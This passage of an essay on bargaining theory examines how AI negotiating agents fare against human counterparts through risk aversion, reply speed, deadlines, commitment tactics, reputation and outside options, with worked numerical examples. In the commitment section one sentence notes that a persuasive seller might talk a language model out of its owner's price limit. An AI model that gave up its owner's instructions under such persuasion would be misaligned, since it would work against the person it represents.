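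The parties can also undo the reversal by shifting the risk to the agent. If the agent can take the prize and pay the human a fixed sum, Nash's solution sets the payment at about $48. This is less than the $50 that a risk-neutral human would get, and both sides prefer it to the lottery. Li, Sun and colleagues explain the difference in *Risk Aversion in the Nash Bargaining Problem with Uncertainty*. Greater risk aversion weakens a party's position, but it also changes how much there is to gain from agreeing. If the agreement is risky, the gain shrinks, and the opponent may end up worse off. If disagreement is risky, the gain grows, and the opponent benefits from both effects. A risk-neutral opponent that can take over all the risk always benefits from the other party's greater risk aversion.

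In a related result, *Prudence in Bargaining* (White) finds that a risk-averse party typically receives more when its payoff from a deal becomes uncertain, because it bargains as if it were more patient. White compares this to people saving more when their income is uncertain. Sometimes the party ends up better off than it would with a certain payoff. *Risk Aversion in Bargaining* (Murnighan, Roth and Schoumaker, 1988) reports early laboratory tests that supported both the standard result and Roth and Rothblum's exception, though the effects may be small. *Bargaining with a Residual Claimant* (Embrey, Hyndman and Riedl, 2014) found that being left with the risky remainder of a surplus did not harm a bargainer.

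### Standoffs

In *The role of risk aversion in a simple bargaining model*, Osborne found another reversal, in a setting where the deal itself carries no risk. The model is a war of attrition, in which both sides make fixed demands that add up to more than the surplus, and each waits for the other to concede. Neither knows how risk-averse the other is. When the two sides come from separate populations, such as buyers and sellers, an increase in risk aversion on one side can hurt the other, even though more risk-averse people concede earlier, which ought to help their opponents.

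Suppose each side demands 60 out of 100, and the surplus shrinks steadily to zero over an hour. A party that concedes at the start gets 40, and one that outlasts its opponent gets close to 60. Waiting for the first hundredth of the hour reduces the 40 by 0.4, but brings a gain of about 20 if the other side concedes in that time. A risk-neutral party is therefore indifferent between conceding and waiting if the chance of that concession is 2 percent. A risk-averse party with square-root utility needs a chance of 2.2 percent.

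In the equilibrium that Osborne considers most robust, each side's pattern of concessions keeps some members of the other side indifferent about when to concede. If some sellers become more risk-averse, buyers must concede sooner on average to keep those sellers indifferent. Bolder sellers then benefit from holding out longer, and bolder buyers end up with less.

It is hard to see how people would reach such an equilibrium quickly, because buyers don't aim to keep sellers indifferent when they decide whether to concede early. The result also depends on whether both parties come from a single population. When they do, Osborne found that risk aversion helps the opponent, as the standard theory predicts. AI buyers facing human sellers would form two populations, but people who both buy and sell in one market might form only one. When Osborne let the parties choose between two opening demands,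 the model had too many equilibria to predict the effect of risk aversion.

### Which deals fit the standard result

The standard result applies to an ordinary sale at a fixed price if a refusal may end the talks. It should be strongest where failing to agree is a gamble, as with insurance. Viaene, Veugelers and Dedene (2002), in *Insurance bargaining under risk aversion*, cite a proof by Kihlstrom and Roth that an insurer expects more profit when it bargains with a more risk-averse client. Li and colleagues extended this to insurers that are also risk-averse. Lawsuits are similar, because a settlement is certain and the outcome of a trial is not. An injured person who is afraid of losing in court may accept a smaller settlement from a company that handles thousands of claims.

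Roth and Rothblum's exception applies to deals that divide an uncertain result. Someone who gives up a salary for a share of a new company's profits may end up worse off, so a more risk-averse person needs a larger share. Performance pay also exposes a manager to risk. The employer cannot take over all of it, because a manager on fixed pay would have less reason to work hard. Li and colleagues show that the employer gains from a manager's risk aversion if the results of the work are predictable enough. Otherwise, the cost of compensating the manager for risk can outweigh the employer's stronger bargaining position. Osborne's exception is relevant to standoffs such as strikes, where each side has fixed its demands and waits for the other to give in.

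A firm whose agents conduct thousands of negotiations can often take on the other side's risk, for example by paying a supplier a fixed price instead of a share of sales. Many of its deals would then fit the standard result. Its advantage still depends on its agents being less averse to the risk of losing a deal than the people they face. Those people could reduce the advantage by delegating to a risk-neutral agent of their own.

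## Speed of response and frequency of offers

A piano seller may take hours to answer an offer, while the buyer's AI agent can reply within a second. Small changes in the rules of the exchange can determine whether this speed helps the agent.

People use the word "speed" for three things. The first is the frequency of offers, which applies to the talks as a whole. For example, a website might let each side make one offer a day or one a second. The second is reply time, which can differ greatly between parties in the same talks. The third is winning a race to make the first offer.

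### More frequent offers

When both sides can make offers more often, the first proposer's advantage soon becomes negligible. If delay reduces each side's gain by 10 percent per day, the party that opens gets about 53 percent of the surplus with one offer a day and 50.1 percent with one an hour. With one a second, it gets about three thousandths of a cent more than half of a $100 surplus. The agent therefore gains almost nothing by opening first if it and the seller can keep exchanging offers. Being first matters more when several buyers want the same piano, or when the recipient doesn't compare offers. In one simulated market, AI buyers did favour whichever proposal reached them first.

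This result assumes that each side loses less in a shorter round. But reading and weighing an offer takes a person about the same effort however quickly the next one follows. Binmore and colleagues describe a version of Rubinstein's model in which each side pays a fixed cost per round instead of losing a percentage. The side with the lower cost gets everything if it opens, and everything minus its own cost per round if the other side opens. If a round costs the agent one cent and the seller a dollar's worth of effort, a seller who opens gets one cent of the $100. The seller would still get only 99 cents if the agent's cost were 99 cents, so the model is a poor guide to the size of the effect. It does suggest that a rapid exchange of messages could wear down the human side.

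### When one side takes longer to reply

The rounds in Rubinstein's model all have the same length, but the argument also works if the length of a round depends on who refused the last offer. Suppose either side can accept an offer immediately, while a counter-offer takes the agent 1 second and the seller 60 seconds. Both discount at the same rate, r per second. As before, x is the agent's share when the agent makes the offer, and y is the agent's share when the seller does.

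A seller who refuses has to wait 60 seconds to propose a deal that leaves it 1 − y. The agent therefore offers just enough to match that, so 1 − x = e^(−60r) × (1 − y). An agent that refuses waits only 1 second to get x, so y = e^(−r) × x. Combining the two conditions gives

x = (1 − e^(−60r)) / (1 − e^(−61r)).

When the delays are short, the numerator is about 60r and the denominator about 61r, so the discount rate r cancels out. The agent gets 60/61 of the surplus, or about 98 percent. In general, if the agent takes time a to reply and the seller takes time s, the agent's share tends to s/(a + s) as the delays get shorter. The seller loses sixty times as much by refusing an offer as the agent does.

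If the discount rates also differ, the split depends on each side's rate multiplied by its reply time. With rates r₁ for the agent and r₂ for the seller, and reply times a and s, the agent's share tends to r₂s/(r₁a + r₂s). A seller who takes sixty times as long to reply as the agent gets only 14 percent even if it is ten times as patient, and would have to be sixty times as patient to get half.

The figure of 98 has the same weakness as the splits for one-second rounds, since it depends on losses too small to notice. The formula is more believable when slow replies take weeks, for example when one company's board has to approve each counter-offer and the other side can answer the next morning. A seller can also avoid the disadvantage fairly easily by preparing a counter-offer in advance or using their own agent. A rule that made the buyer's agent wait a minute before each counter-offer would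 also remove the disadvantage.

### The time it takes to say yes

The derivation assumed that the seller can accept at once and is slow only when making a counter-offer. But many people check their messages only now and then, so they take a while to give any answer, even to accept an offer.

Suppose the seller takes 60 seconds to accept an offer or make a counter-offer, and the agent takes 1 second to do either. If the seller refuses the agent's offer and makes a counter-offer, the agent can accept it one second later, so refusing delays a deal by one second. If the agent refuses the seller's offer, the seller takes 60 seconds to accept the agent's counter-offer, so refusing delays a deal by 60 seconds. This reverses the shares, and the agent gets 1/61 of the surplus, or less than 2 percent.

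Between these extremes, the advantage depends on how much of the seller's minute passes before the seller can accept and how much goes to preparing a counter-offer. If the seller needs 30 seconds to accept and 60 to make a counter-offer, a refusal by the seller delays agreement by 31 seconds and a refusal by the agent delays it by 30, so they split the surplus almost evenly. A human who accepts quickly but is slow to make counter-offers is at a disadvantage against fast software, while one who is hard to reach has the advantage, consistent with Schelling's point about the unreachable bargainer.

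An agent could try to gain the same advantage by answering slowly on purpose. But once a good offer arrives, the agent would do better to accept immediately, and a seller who knows this will not treat the slowness as fixed. The tactic works only if the agent cannot answer sooner, for instance because its owner has set it to open messages once a day and the seller can verify this.

Silence can also help a party without committing it to anything. In the model in *Strategic Delay in Bargaining* (Admati and Perry, 1987), the parties choose how long to wait between offers, and a party can signal that it is in a strong position by waiting. The delay does not vanish as the minimum time between offers becomes small.

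For example, suppose a seller doesn't know how patient a buyer is. The seller and an ordinary buyer each lose 10 percent a day, while a patient buyer loses 1 percent. With frequent offers, the seller would concede about 50 if it believed the buyer was ordinary and about 91 if it believed the buyer was patient. An ordinary buyer could pass as patient by staying silent for six days, but the 91 would then be worth only 48 to them, so they would rather settle for 50 at once. To a patient buyer, the 91 would still be worth about 86. Faster messages don't shorten the six-day wait, because its length depends on how fast the ordinary buyer's gain shrinks. An agent that answers everything within a second can't show patience by waiting, but it also avoids the hesitations that reveal how tempting a person found an offer.

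### Choosing when to speak

All these calculations assume that the parties take turns, so the agent can't send a second offer while the seller is still considering the first, as it could in real messaging. Binmore and colleagues raise a related objection to the alternating-offers model, that a player who has just refused an offer has no reason to wait for the next round before making a counter-offer. They answer that the objection is somewhat weaker when rounds are very short, but this helps less when one side's rounds are short and the other's are long.

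*A Non-cooperative Bargaining Model with Strategically Timed Offers* (Perry and Reny, 1993) lets players decide whether and when to make an offer. The only restriction is that a player who has made an offer must wait a fixed time before making another. If both players can react arbitrarily quickly, every subgame-perfect equilibrium resembles Rubinstein's and wastes none of the surplus. If reacting takes time, some equilibria involve delay, and the possible delay grows without limit as reaction times increase. A slow human can therefore make the talks less predictable, apart from any share of the surplus lost to the faster side.

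Sákovics (1993), in *Delay in bargaining games with complete information*, also studied bargaining in continuous time and found that several equilibria are possible. According to Smith (1998), in *Rethinking Bargaining Theory*, both papers find that if players react instantly and offers must stand for some minimum time, the possible payoffs lie between the outcome of Rubinstein's model when one side goes first and its outcome when the other does. Those two outcomes are very close together if the minimum time is short.

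If the faster side can make more offers, it may benefit from their number. *A Continuous-Time Model of Multilateral Bargaining* (Ambrus and Lu, 2013) describes bargaining in which chances to make an offer arrive at random times before a deadline. Suppose two very patient parties have a long time to negotiate, and the agent gets sixty chances for each one the seller gets. The agent's expected share is again 60/61, because whoever has the chance to propose can claim whatever the other would lose by waiting for the next one. Varying how often each side's chances arrive can produce almost any split. But an offer counts in this model only if the other side considers it immediately, so sixty messages that a seller reads together are closer to one chance than to sixty.

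### The last word before a deadline

Suppose the seller has to sell the piano by six o'clock. If one party makes an offer just before six, the other can only accept it or forgo the sale. In theory, the party making that offer can keep almost the whole surplus. Both sides foresee this, so the threat of a late ultimatum affects every earlier offer.

More frequent offers do not remove the advantage of making the last offer. Let D be the fraction of its value that a gain keeps if it arrives at the deadline instead of now, and assume D is the same for both sides. With many short rounds, the last proposer gets a share of about (1 + D)/2. If waiting until the deadline would reduce the gain's value by 20 percent, the last proposer gets 90 percent. In a sale that has to close this evening, waiting reduces the value very little, so the last proposer gets almost everything. The advantage fades only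 when the deadline is so far away that D is close to zero. The lecture slides *Behavioural Economics* state the same condition for a game with a fixed number of rounds, where the order of moves stops mattering as the players become patient and the horizon becomes long.

A fast agent can make an offer so late that the seller has time to accept it but not to write a counter-offer. This seems to help the agent get the last word, but its speed also lets the seller give it an ultimatum later, because an ultimatum must arrive early enough for the other side to accept it. If the deadline is six o'clock, a seller who takes a minute to accept an offer must receive the agent's by 5:59, while the agent, which can accept in a second, can be given an ultimatum until the last second.

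If both sides could time their messages perfectly, whoever had the turn would wait until just before the deadline and then demand nearly everything. Nobody would offer early, because that would give the other side the turn. Ma and Manove (1993), in *Bargaining with Deadlines and Imperfect Player Control*, studied what happens when each offer takes a random time to arrive, so that waiting too long risks missing the deadline. The parties hold back at first, then make and reject offers, and settle late or sometimes not at all. The expected split is close to even. However, the model assumes that both parties have equally imprecise control. Software that could time a message to the second might get more than half when bargaining with a person who could not.

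The recipient also has to know that an offer is the last one. *What Slips the Mind Stalls the Deal* (Wittbrodt, 2025) shows that when parties are choosing between two courses of action, a bargainer who has lost track of the time may rationally refuse an ultimatum as the deadline approaches. Even an agent that times its final offer perfectly could lose the piano because the seller thought there was time for another round.

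### The case against fixed turns

The most radical objection disputes that making an offer is an advantage at all. Smith and Stacchetti (2005), in *Aspirational Bargaining*, argue that the alternating-offers model gives each proposer a "temporal monopoly", because for a moment only one side can speak and the other must accept or waste part of the surplus by delaying. That suits talks in which each round takes a noticeable time, but in an open conversation people may care about delay and still treat the time it takes to reply as negligible. Smith's earlier paper argues that if proposing were such an advantage, negotiators would compete for the right to speak, whereas many prefer the other side to name a price first.

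Smith and Stacchetti let either party make any offer at any moment. This produces infinitely many equilibria, so they keep only those in which the parties' behaviour depends on what each currently expects to get. In these equilibria, the parties delay because each wants the other to make the first offer, which is a concession. A party gains strength by refusing to make offers, a tactic they compare to the "silent treatment". If one side almost never makes an offer, the other side's expected payoff falls towards zero. When turns are assigned at random, by contrast, a party that rarely gets to propose ends up with almost nothing.

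In one of their examples, the agent and the seller both discount at 10 percent a day, and whoever speaks first makes an offer, which the other accepts, of two thirds of the surplus. Each is willing to wait only if the other is likely enough to make that offer first, which requires each to make its offer at an average rate of one every ten days. They settle after five days on average. Each expects a present value of one third of the surplus, so the delay wastes the remaining third.

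If the seller becomes twice as impatient, the agent has to give in twice as fast to keep the seller willing to wait. The seller is then twice as likely as the agent to receive the generous offer, and its expected share rises from 50 to about 56 percent. This reverses the standard result on patience. The seller is no better off, however, because the larger share only makes up for its greater loss from waiting, and the present value of what it expects is still a third.

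This is a reason to doubt that patience always brings a larger share, but it is weak evidence that impatience does. As in Osborne's standoffs, neither side has a motive to keep the other indifferent. Smith and Stacchetti acknowledge that the equilibrium could adjust to the seller's impatience in other ways, including one that leaves both sides worse off and has no clear effect on the split. Their criticism of fixed turns is more convincing than the reversal. It applies to the 98 percent figure, which comes entirely from a rule about who may speak while the other is thinking.

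Rules about the timing of offers may hardly matter in some negotiations. In Abreu and Gul's *Bargaining and Reputation*, either bargainer may be an obstinate type that always demands the same share and never accepts less. Once both sides have announced their demands, the outcome does not depend on the details of the procedure, as long as both can make offers frequently. A seller who can answer every minute then has as good a chance as an agent that answers every second, and the advantage goes to whichever one the other believes will never give in.

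## Commitment and a reputation for stubbornness

If a piano seller is sure that the buyer's agent will never raise its offer, the seller must accept the offer or lose the sale. A bargainer can create this situation by giving up the freedom to concede. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling recalls coming up with the idea in graduate school and then seeing it in practice during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations.

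### Tying one's own hands

In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling imagines a buyer who values a house at $20,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party to forfeit $5,000 if they pay more than $16,000. Any higher price would then cost the buyer over $21,000, so they would rather walk away. A seller who knows about the bet and prefers $16,000 to no sale has to accept that price. The buyer gains by making their own options worse, which is why Schelling wrote that "weakness is often strength" in bargaining.

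The seller can still try to undo the bet. The third party gets nothing if the house sells for $16,000, so the seller can offer them a small sum to release the buyer and threaten to sell at $16,000 otherwise. The seller then has to negotiate with the third party instead of the buyer, and the bet works if the third party is hard to reach or has little reason to give in. If the buyer bet with many people at once, the releases would be more expensive to arrange.

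Another of Schelling's buyers can commit without a bet, by acting for a board of directors that has authorized up to $16,000 and cannot meet again for several months. The limit helps only if the seller knows about it. A reason for the exact figure also makes a commitment more credible. A union would struggle to convince anyone that $2.07½ an hour was its final demand unless a principle, such as a cost-of-living increase, produced that number.

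### When both sides commit

If both sides commit to demands before learning what the other has done, their demands may add up to more than the surplus. Vincent Crawford gave the first formal account of such clashes in 1982. In his model, both sides announce demands at the same time. Each then learns privately what it would lose by backing down, and chooses whether to hold firm or accept the other's offer. *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (Dutta, 2011) reports that Crawford showed that talks can fail, and that this danger is unavoidable when large losses from backing down are unlikely.

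Weak commitments are the dangerous ones because they tempt both sides to demand too much. Suppose that one commitment in five turns out to be irrevocable, that the rest can be revoked without penalty, and that two sides who are both free to move split a surplus of 100 evenly. If the seller asks for 50, the agent can ask for 50 and be sure of getting it. If the agent demands 90 instead, it gets 54.4 on average, because the seller's commitment will probably fail and the agent loses little when its own does. The seller has the same incentive. When both demand 90, each expects 48, and 4 percent of sales fail. Neither side gains by giving up its commitment alone, because it would then expect only 42.

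If commitments instead hold three times in five, an agent that demands 90 from a seller who asks for 50 gets less than 42 on average. A high demand is now too likely to lead to a clash, so both sides can safely ask for half.

In a chapter of the handbook *Bargaining* (Karagözoğlu and Hyndman, 2022), Topi Miettinen describes a harsher result that he and Tore Ellingsen published in 2008. If each attempt to commit costs a little and might fail, both sides try to commit to taking the whole surplus. When the attempts almost always succeed, almost every negotiation breaks down. The result depends on neither side seeing the other's attempt before making its own. If one side moves first and the other sees its attempt, the first mover leaves the other enough to prefer a deal to a fight.

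Evidence from real disputes is mixed. Miettinen cites a study of American strikes in which the chance of a settlement on any given day stayed about the same however long the strike had lasted. This fits a model in which commitments wear off at random. A study of British health insurance claims found that settlement became more likely with time, as models in which the parties gradually learn each other's private information predict.

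### Paying to back down

Most commitments can be broken at some cost. In Muthoo (1996), *A bargaining model based on the commitment tactic*, each side announces the share it wants and incurs a revocation cost if it accepts less. If the demands are incompatible, Nash's solution determines the deal, with these costs included in the parties' utilities. Muthoo proved that, under certain assumptions about the costs, there is a unique equilibrium in which a party's share rises with its own marginal cost of backing down.

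Suppose the agent loses an extra $3 for every dollar it accepts below its announced demand, and the seller loses an extra $1. Giving up a dollar then costs the agent $4 in total and the seller $2. If both announced $50, giving up a dollar would cost the agent 8 percent of its gain and the seller 4 percent. Under Nash's solution, the side that would lose the smaller percentage concedes, so the agent could ask for slightly more than $50 and the seller would have to accept slightly less. The agent can keep raising its demand until it asks for $67 and the seller asks for $33, where giving up a dollar would cost each of them 6 percent.

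For any two linear costs, k₁ and k₂ per dollar, the same reasoning gives the first party a share of

(1 + k₁) / (2 + k₁ + k₂).

If their revocation costs are equal, the parties split the surplus evenly. If the seller can back down for free and the agent loses $9 for each dollar it concedes, the agent gets 91 percent. Neither party pays a revocation cost in this equilibrium, because their demands add up to the surplus.

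Asking for too much can strengthen the other side's commitment by leaving it too little to gain from conceding. Dutta (2012), in *Essays on the Impact of Commitment on Bargaining and Efficiency*, replaces Nash's solution with a final stage in which each side either sticks to its demand or accepts the other's offer. Suppose each dollar conceded again costs the agent $3 and the seller $1, and the agent demands 95. Anticipating this, the seller can demand 11. The demands now overlap by 6, so a seller who backed down would get 5 and pay 6, which is worse than no deal. The agent backs down instead, because it would still keep 71 after its costs. In this version, the agent's share can be anything from 60 to 80 percent.

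The same author's *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (Dutta, 2023), published in the *Review of Economic Studies*, adds further rounds and impatience. If neither side concedes, both make new demands in the next round, and neither pays for having changed its mind in between. Suppose the parties never settle on a course that both would like to replace. They then agree at once. As the revocation costs become very large while their ratio stays fixed, the range of possible splits shrinks to a single one. With linear utilities, the ratio of the agent's share to the seller's is

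(k₁ / k₂) × (1 − δ₂) / (1 − δ₁),

where the δs are the discount factors for one round. With factors of 0.99 for the agent and 0.90 for the seller, and equal revocation costs, the agent gets 91 percent. But if backing down costs the seller ten times as much as it costs the agent, they split the surplus evenly. A union official who would lose their job by conceding could therefore hold their own against far more patient software.

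This limit matches a rule Ehud Kalai proposed in 1977, which keeps the two parties' utilities in a fixed ratio. Dutta uses an example from Kalai to show how the rule differs from Nash's. Two people divide 100 chips, which the first can exchange for $3 each and the second for $1 each. Nash's solution gives each person 50 chips. With equal patience and equal revocation costs, Dutta's model gives the first person 25 chips and the second 75, so both end up with $75. The cost of backing down depends on how many chips a person gives up, and a given penalty matters less to someone who gets $3 per chip, so the first person's commitment is weaker.

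### Can software bind itself?

Dutta traces people's revocation costs to voters who punish backing down, penalties in a negotiator's contract and the loss of face. A program has none of these by nature, so its revocation cost has to come from its owner or from how it is set up.

Suppose the piano buyer adds "never pay more than $510" to the agent's instructions. The buyer can delete this limit in seconds, and would rather do so than lose a piano worth $600 to them if the seller holds out for $540. A seller who understands this will ignore the agent's firmness and write to the buyer, much as Schelling's house seller would approach the third party. The strength of the commitment therefore depends on how reluctant the buyer is to edit the prompt. A persuasive seller might also talk a language model out of its instructions, so a payment account that holds only $510 would be a firmer limit.

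Removing the agent's authority to concede works if the owner is also out of reach. An owner who is at sea until the sale closes is like the board that cannot meet, provided the seller can verify that the owner is unreachable. In a large company, a rule that only a monthly committee can change spending limits might have the same effect.

Published code could make a commitment easier to verify. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* argues that computer systems could be much better at showing other agents how they work and at making commitments that depend on what others do. It also mentions smart contracts, programs that carry out the terms of a deal automatically. A smart contract could replace the third party in Schelling's bet, so the seller would have nobody to pay to release the buyer. The buyer would deposit $100 and lose it if they bought the piano for more than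 $510. But the contract would have to detect a private sale at a higher price, which is difficult.

To trust an agent's commitment, the seller has to read its code and know that the agent is running the published version and that nobody can replace it before the deal closes. Publishing the code can also hurt the agent's owner. If the code starts by offering $510 and raises the offer to $590 after enough refusals, a seller who reads it will keep refusing until the offer reaches $590.

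Even a rule that nobody can change may have gaps. Schelling pointed out that you can free an opponent from a commitment by showing that a concession is compatible with it. The seller could offer the piano for $510 and the stool for $40, and an agent whose rule covers only pianos could accept. Dutta describes a similar case in the talks between Canada and the United States about Arctic waters from 1985 to 1988. Canada's public claim to sovereignty left its negotiators little room to compromise, but in a later round they avoided the question of sovereignty and in effect backed down.

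If two agents have each published a rule to accept nothing below 80, they cannot make a deal. Agents that can read each other's code could avoid this with conditional rules, such as demanding 80 from an ordinary opponent but settling for 50 with one that has the same rule. Miettinen cites a proof by Adam Kalai and colleagues that such commitments can support a very wide range of outcomes, so although they can prevent a breakdown, the theory does not predict who gains from them.

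### Pretending to be obstinate

An agent that is free to concede can still profit if the seller thinks it might be unable to. In Abreu and Gul's model, each side has a small chance of being an obstinate type and is otherwise flexible. After the two sides announce incompatible demands, each waits for the other to concede, as in Osborne's model of standoffs. Flexible parties imitate obstinate ones because any other offer would reveal that they are flexible, and the other side would then hold out until they conceded.

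Suppose the agent and the human seller both demand 60, and each has a 1 percent chance of being obstinate. The discount rate is 0.01 a day for the agent and 0.05 for the human. The human would get 40 by conceding, so the human loses 5 percent of 40, or 2, for each day of waiting. If the agent concedes, the human gets 60 instead, a gain of 20. Waiting is therefore worthwhile for the human only if the agent concedes at a rate of at least 10 percent a day. The agent loses only 0.4 a day by waiting, so it is willing to wait if the human concedes at a rate of 2 percent a day.

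In equilibrium, each side concedes at exactly the rate that leaves the other indifferent. If αᵢ and αⱼ are the two demands as fractions of the surplus and rⱼ is the other side's discount rate, party i's rate is

λᵢ = rⱼ(1 − αᵢ) / (αᵢ + αⱼ − 1).

As flexible parties concede, those who remain are more likely to be obstinate. The agent's reputation for obstinacy therefore grows by about 10 percent a day and reaches certainty after 46 days. The human's grows by only 2 percent a day and would take 230 days. The agent's reputation grows faster because the human is impatient. Flexible agents have to concede often to keep an impatient human waiting, so each day without a concession is stronger evidence that the agent is obstinate.

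Without early concessions, the agent's reputation for obstinacy would reach certainty before the human's. A flexible human has no reason to hold out after that point, so most concede at the start. The probability of an immediate concession is 1 − 0.01 × 0.01^(−0.02/0.10), or about 0.975, which means that about 975 of 1,000 human sellers concede at once. Of the 25 who remain, 10 are obstinate. This raises the human's reputation from 1 percent to 40 percent and lets it reach certainty on the same day as the agent's. A flexible agent expects 59.5 out of 100, and a flexible human expects 40.

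The human could start on equal terms only if the agent initially thought the human was 40 percent likely to be obstinate. The result is more extreme when the initial suspicion is smaller. If each side is obstinate with probability 0.1 percent, the human concedes immediately with probability 0.996, because reputations take longer to build and the extra time favours the side whose reputation grows faster. If the two sides are equally patient, neither concedes at the start, and the delay uses up a fifth of the surplus.

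Demanding too much weakens the agent here, as it does in Dutta's model. If the agent demands 95, it offers the human 5, so the human loses only 0.25 a day by waiting. Flexible agents then need to concede only rarely, so their reputation grows slowly. The agent now loses the race and gives in at once with probability 0.82. When obstinate types are rare and make many different demands, Abreu and Gul find that the parties' payoffs are inversely proportional to their discount rates. The agent in this example would then get 83 and the human 17, the same split as in Rubinstein's model with frequent offers.

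These results require both sides to agree on the probabilities and work out the same equilibrium. Jack Fanning and Alexander Wolitzky's survey in Karagözoğlu and Hyndman's handbook describes a related model by Wolitzky that drops this assumption. In it, a bargainer announces in advance how its demand will change over time. If it knows only that the other side is rational, the largest share of the surplus it can guarantee itself is 1/(1 − ln z), where z is the chance that the announcement binds it. When z is 1 percent, that share is about 18 percent. To guarantee it, the bargainer must start by demanding 18 percent and raise the demand to make up for any delay. That is still a large share for a 1 percent chance of being bound, but it is far less than 59.5 percent.

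Wolitzky also showed that the prediction can fail if some bargainers act tough for a long time and then accept anything. If these are more common than truly obstinate bargainers, the other side has reason to wait them out. Agents whose owners can edit their prompts could behave this way. A seller might learn that most owners whose agents call an offer final relent after a week, and would then not be persuaded by firmness until the week was over.

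### One agent and thousands of sellers

A firm whose agent buys ten thousand pianos can use a reputation for stubbornness in every purchase, while a person who sells one piano can profit from it only once. Schelling made this point about a union that bargains with many employers, one of which is a management with a single plant. The union can say that conceding to this management would weaken it in all its other negotiations, but the management has no other negotiations to cite.

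Game theorists model this situation as one long-run player meeting a series of short-run players, each of whom plays once and knows what happened before. Fanning and Wolitzky cite Drew Fudenberg and David Levine's result that a patient enough long-run player gets nearly as much as it would if it could commit, provided there is some chance that it always follows the strategy it would most like to commit to.

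The reason is that only a few opponents can expect to gain from testing it. Suppose the firm's agent demands 80 out of a surplus of 100 from every seller. A seller can accept 20 or refuse, and after a refusal the agent either gives in and splits the surplus evenly or lets the sale fail. Refusing pays only if the seller thinks the chance that the agent will hold firm is below 60 percent. Each time a seller refuses and the agent holds firm, later sellers have seen an outcome that they gave less than a 60 percent chance, but that was certain if the agent was obstinate. The probability they give to the agent being obstinate therefore rises by at least two thirds. If it starts at 1 percent, it passes 60 percent after at most nine refusals, and from then on every seller accepts.

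Nine failed sales cost the firm less than a tenth of a percent of what it earns from ten thousand sales. By holding out, each of the nine sellers lost their only sale, with no later ones to make up the loss, and only made the agent look more stubborn to the next seller.

Reputation also gives the owner a reason not to edit the prompt. Suppose the firm has a hundred purchases left to make. Giving in to one determined seller would save a deal worth 50, but it would also show every seller that the agent can be pushed into concessions, and the firm could then lose 30 on each later purchase. Software may have an advantage over human negotiators, since every copy can apply the same rule, while a tired employee might make an exception.

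A buying agent's reputation for stubbornness depends on sellers seeing its record. Schelling noted that staking a reputation requires other people to know both the original offer and the final outcome. A public log of the agent's offers and prices would give sellers this information. Sellers who feared a stubborn buyer could therefore gain from a marketplace that kept past negotiations private.

The two sides may also bargain repeatedly, as when a supplier renews a contract with the same retailer every month. Schmidt (1993), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Characterization in Repeated Games with Conflicting Interests*, studied games in which the strategy one player would most like to commit to, such as demanding practically the whole surplus, leaves the other with only the payoff it can guarantee itself. If there is some chance that the first player is bound to that strategy, it gets at least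 its commitment payoff in every equilibrium as its discount factor approaches 1. Without that chance, almost any division can be an equilibrium of a long relationship between patient players. A supplier can use the same tactic, but it needs similar patience to profit from it.

### Sellers who can leave

A reputation for stubbornness cannot make a seller accept less than they could get elsewhere, but this protects sellers as a group only when enough of them can leave. Suppose half the sellers have a dealer's offer of $530, which gives them a gain of 30. If the firm's agent insists on a gain of 80, it leaves sellers only 20, so those with the dealer's offer take it and the firm earns an average of 40 per seller. If the agent demanded slightly less than 70, it would keep them all. But if only one seller in ten had such an offer, the firm would do better to insist on 80 and let that one go.

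The option to leave can also remove the reason to pretend to be obstinate. Fanning and Wolitzky describe a model by Olivier Compte and Philippe Jehiel in which either side can quit at any time. Suppose two equally patient parties each demand 60 of a surplus of 100, and each could get 45 elsewhere. A party that became convinced the other was obstinate would leave with 45 instead of accepting 40. Imitating an obstinate type would therefore drive the other side away without winning a concession, so flexible parties stop pretending and split the surplus evenly. This argument is strongest when obstinate types make only a few, aggressive demands. If some of them demand 52, accepting the remaining 48 is better than leaving, and imitating them becomes worthwhile again.

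In a large market, the value of leaving a negotiation depends on how the next one will go. Alp Atakan and Mehmet Ekmekci modelled firms and workers who can leave one negotiation and quickly find another partner. If one side usually conceded at the start, nobody on the other side would settle for less, because they could expect their next partner to give in. Immediate concessions therefore disappear when both sides enter the market at the same rate and search costs are close to zero. If both sides demand 60 out of 100, each expects only 40, and standoffs waste the remaining 20.

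## Copies, parallel negotiation and outside options

Being able to leave for another buyer gives a piano seller some protection against a stubborn AI agent, and the agent is protected in the same way if it can leave for another seller. A person finds alternatives slowly, by visiting one seller after another, while an agent can run a copy of itself for each seller and talk to all of them in the same hour. How much this improves the deal for the agent's owner depends on how good the alternatives are and how the copies use them.

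### When an alternative changes the deal

Under the outside option principle, an alternative raises a party's share only if it is worth more than the party would get by bargaining without it, and the share then rises only to the alternative's value. Suppose an agent and an equally patient counterpart would split a surplus of 100 evenly. An alternative worth 40 leaves the agent's share at 50, because the agent would not leave for it, just as the piano seller would not leave for the dealer's $530. An alternative worth 60 raises the agent's share to 60.

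*An Outside Option Experiment* (Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, 1989) compared the outside option principle with a common shortcut, which treats the alternative as the disagreement point and splits the rest evenly. The shortcut would give the agent 70 with an alternative worth 40, and 80 with one worth 60. The outside option principle predicted the results better than the shortcut, which suits the breakdown model instead.

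The principle also depends on when a party can leave. The survey by Binmore and colleagues assumes face-to-face bargaining, where a party can leave only after refusing an offer, so the other side always has a last chance to keep it. They also cite Shaked's model of fast telephone markets, where a party can leave as soon as the other side refuses its offer. It can then present the offer as final, and in some equilibria the other side believes it. Sloof's *Opting Out* (2005) tested a prediction that first proposers get much more when they can leave in this way. The results confirmed it once Sloof allowed for participants who disliked unequal splits. An agent with forty conversations open can leave any of them at any moment, so its position is closer to that of a party in the telephone market.

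An alternative can even hurt the party that has it. *Positive and Negative Selection in Bargaining* (2022) considers a seller who doesn't know how much a buyer values the good. If buyers have no alternative, those who value the good least wait for a price cut, which tempts the seller to lower the price. If buyers have an alternative worth even a little, those who value the good least leave instead, and the seller can keep the price high. But the paper shows that this difference disappears if a very small fraction of buyers are optimistic.

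### One at a time or all at once

A second potential partner may not help a party that can talk to only one at a time. Binmore and colleagues' survey gives an example with one seller, who would accept any price above zero, and two buyers, who value the good at 120 and 100. Suppose the seller telephones the buyer who values it at 120 and can switch to the other whenever it is the seller's turn to make an offer. The price is then about 60, the same as it would be without the second buyer. Switching would only start the same kind of negotiation with someone who values the good less, so the threat to switch is not credible.

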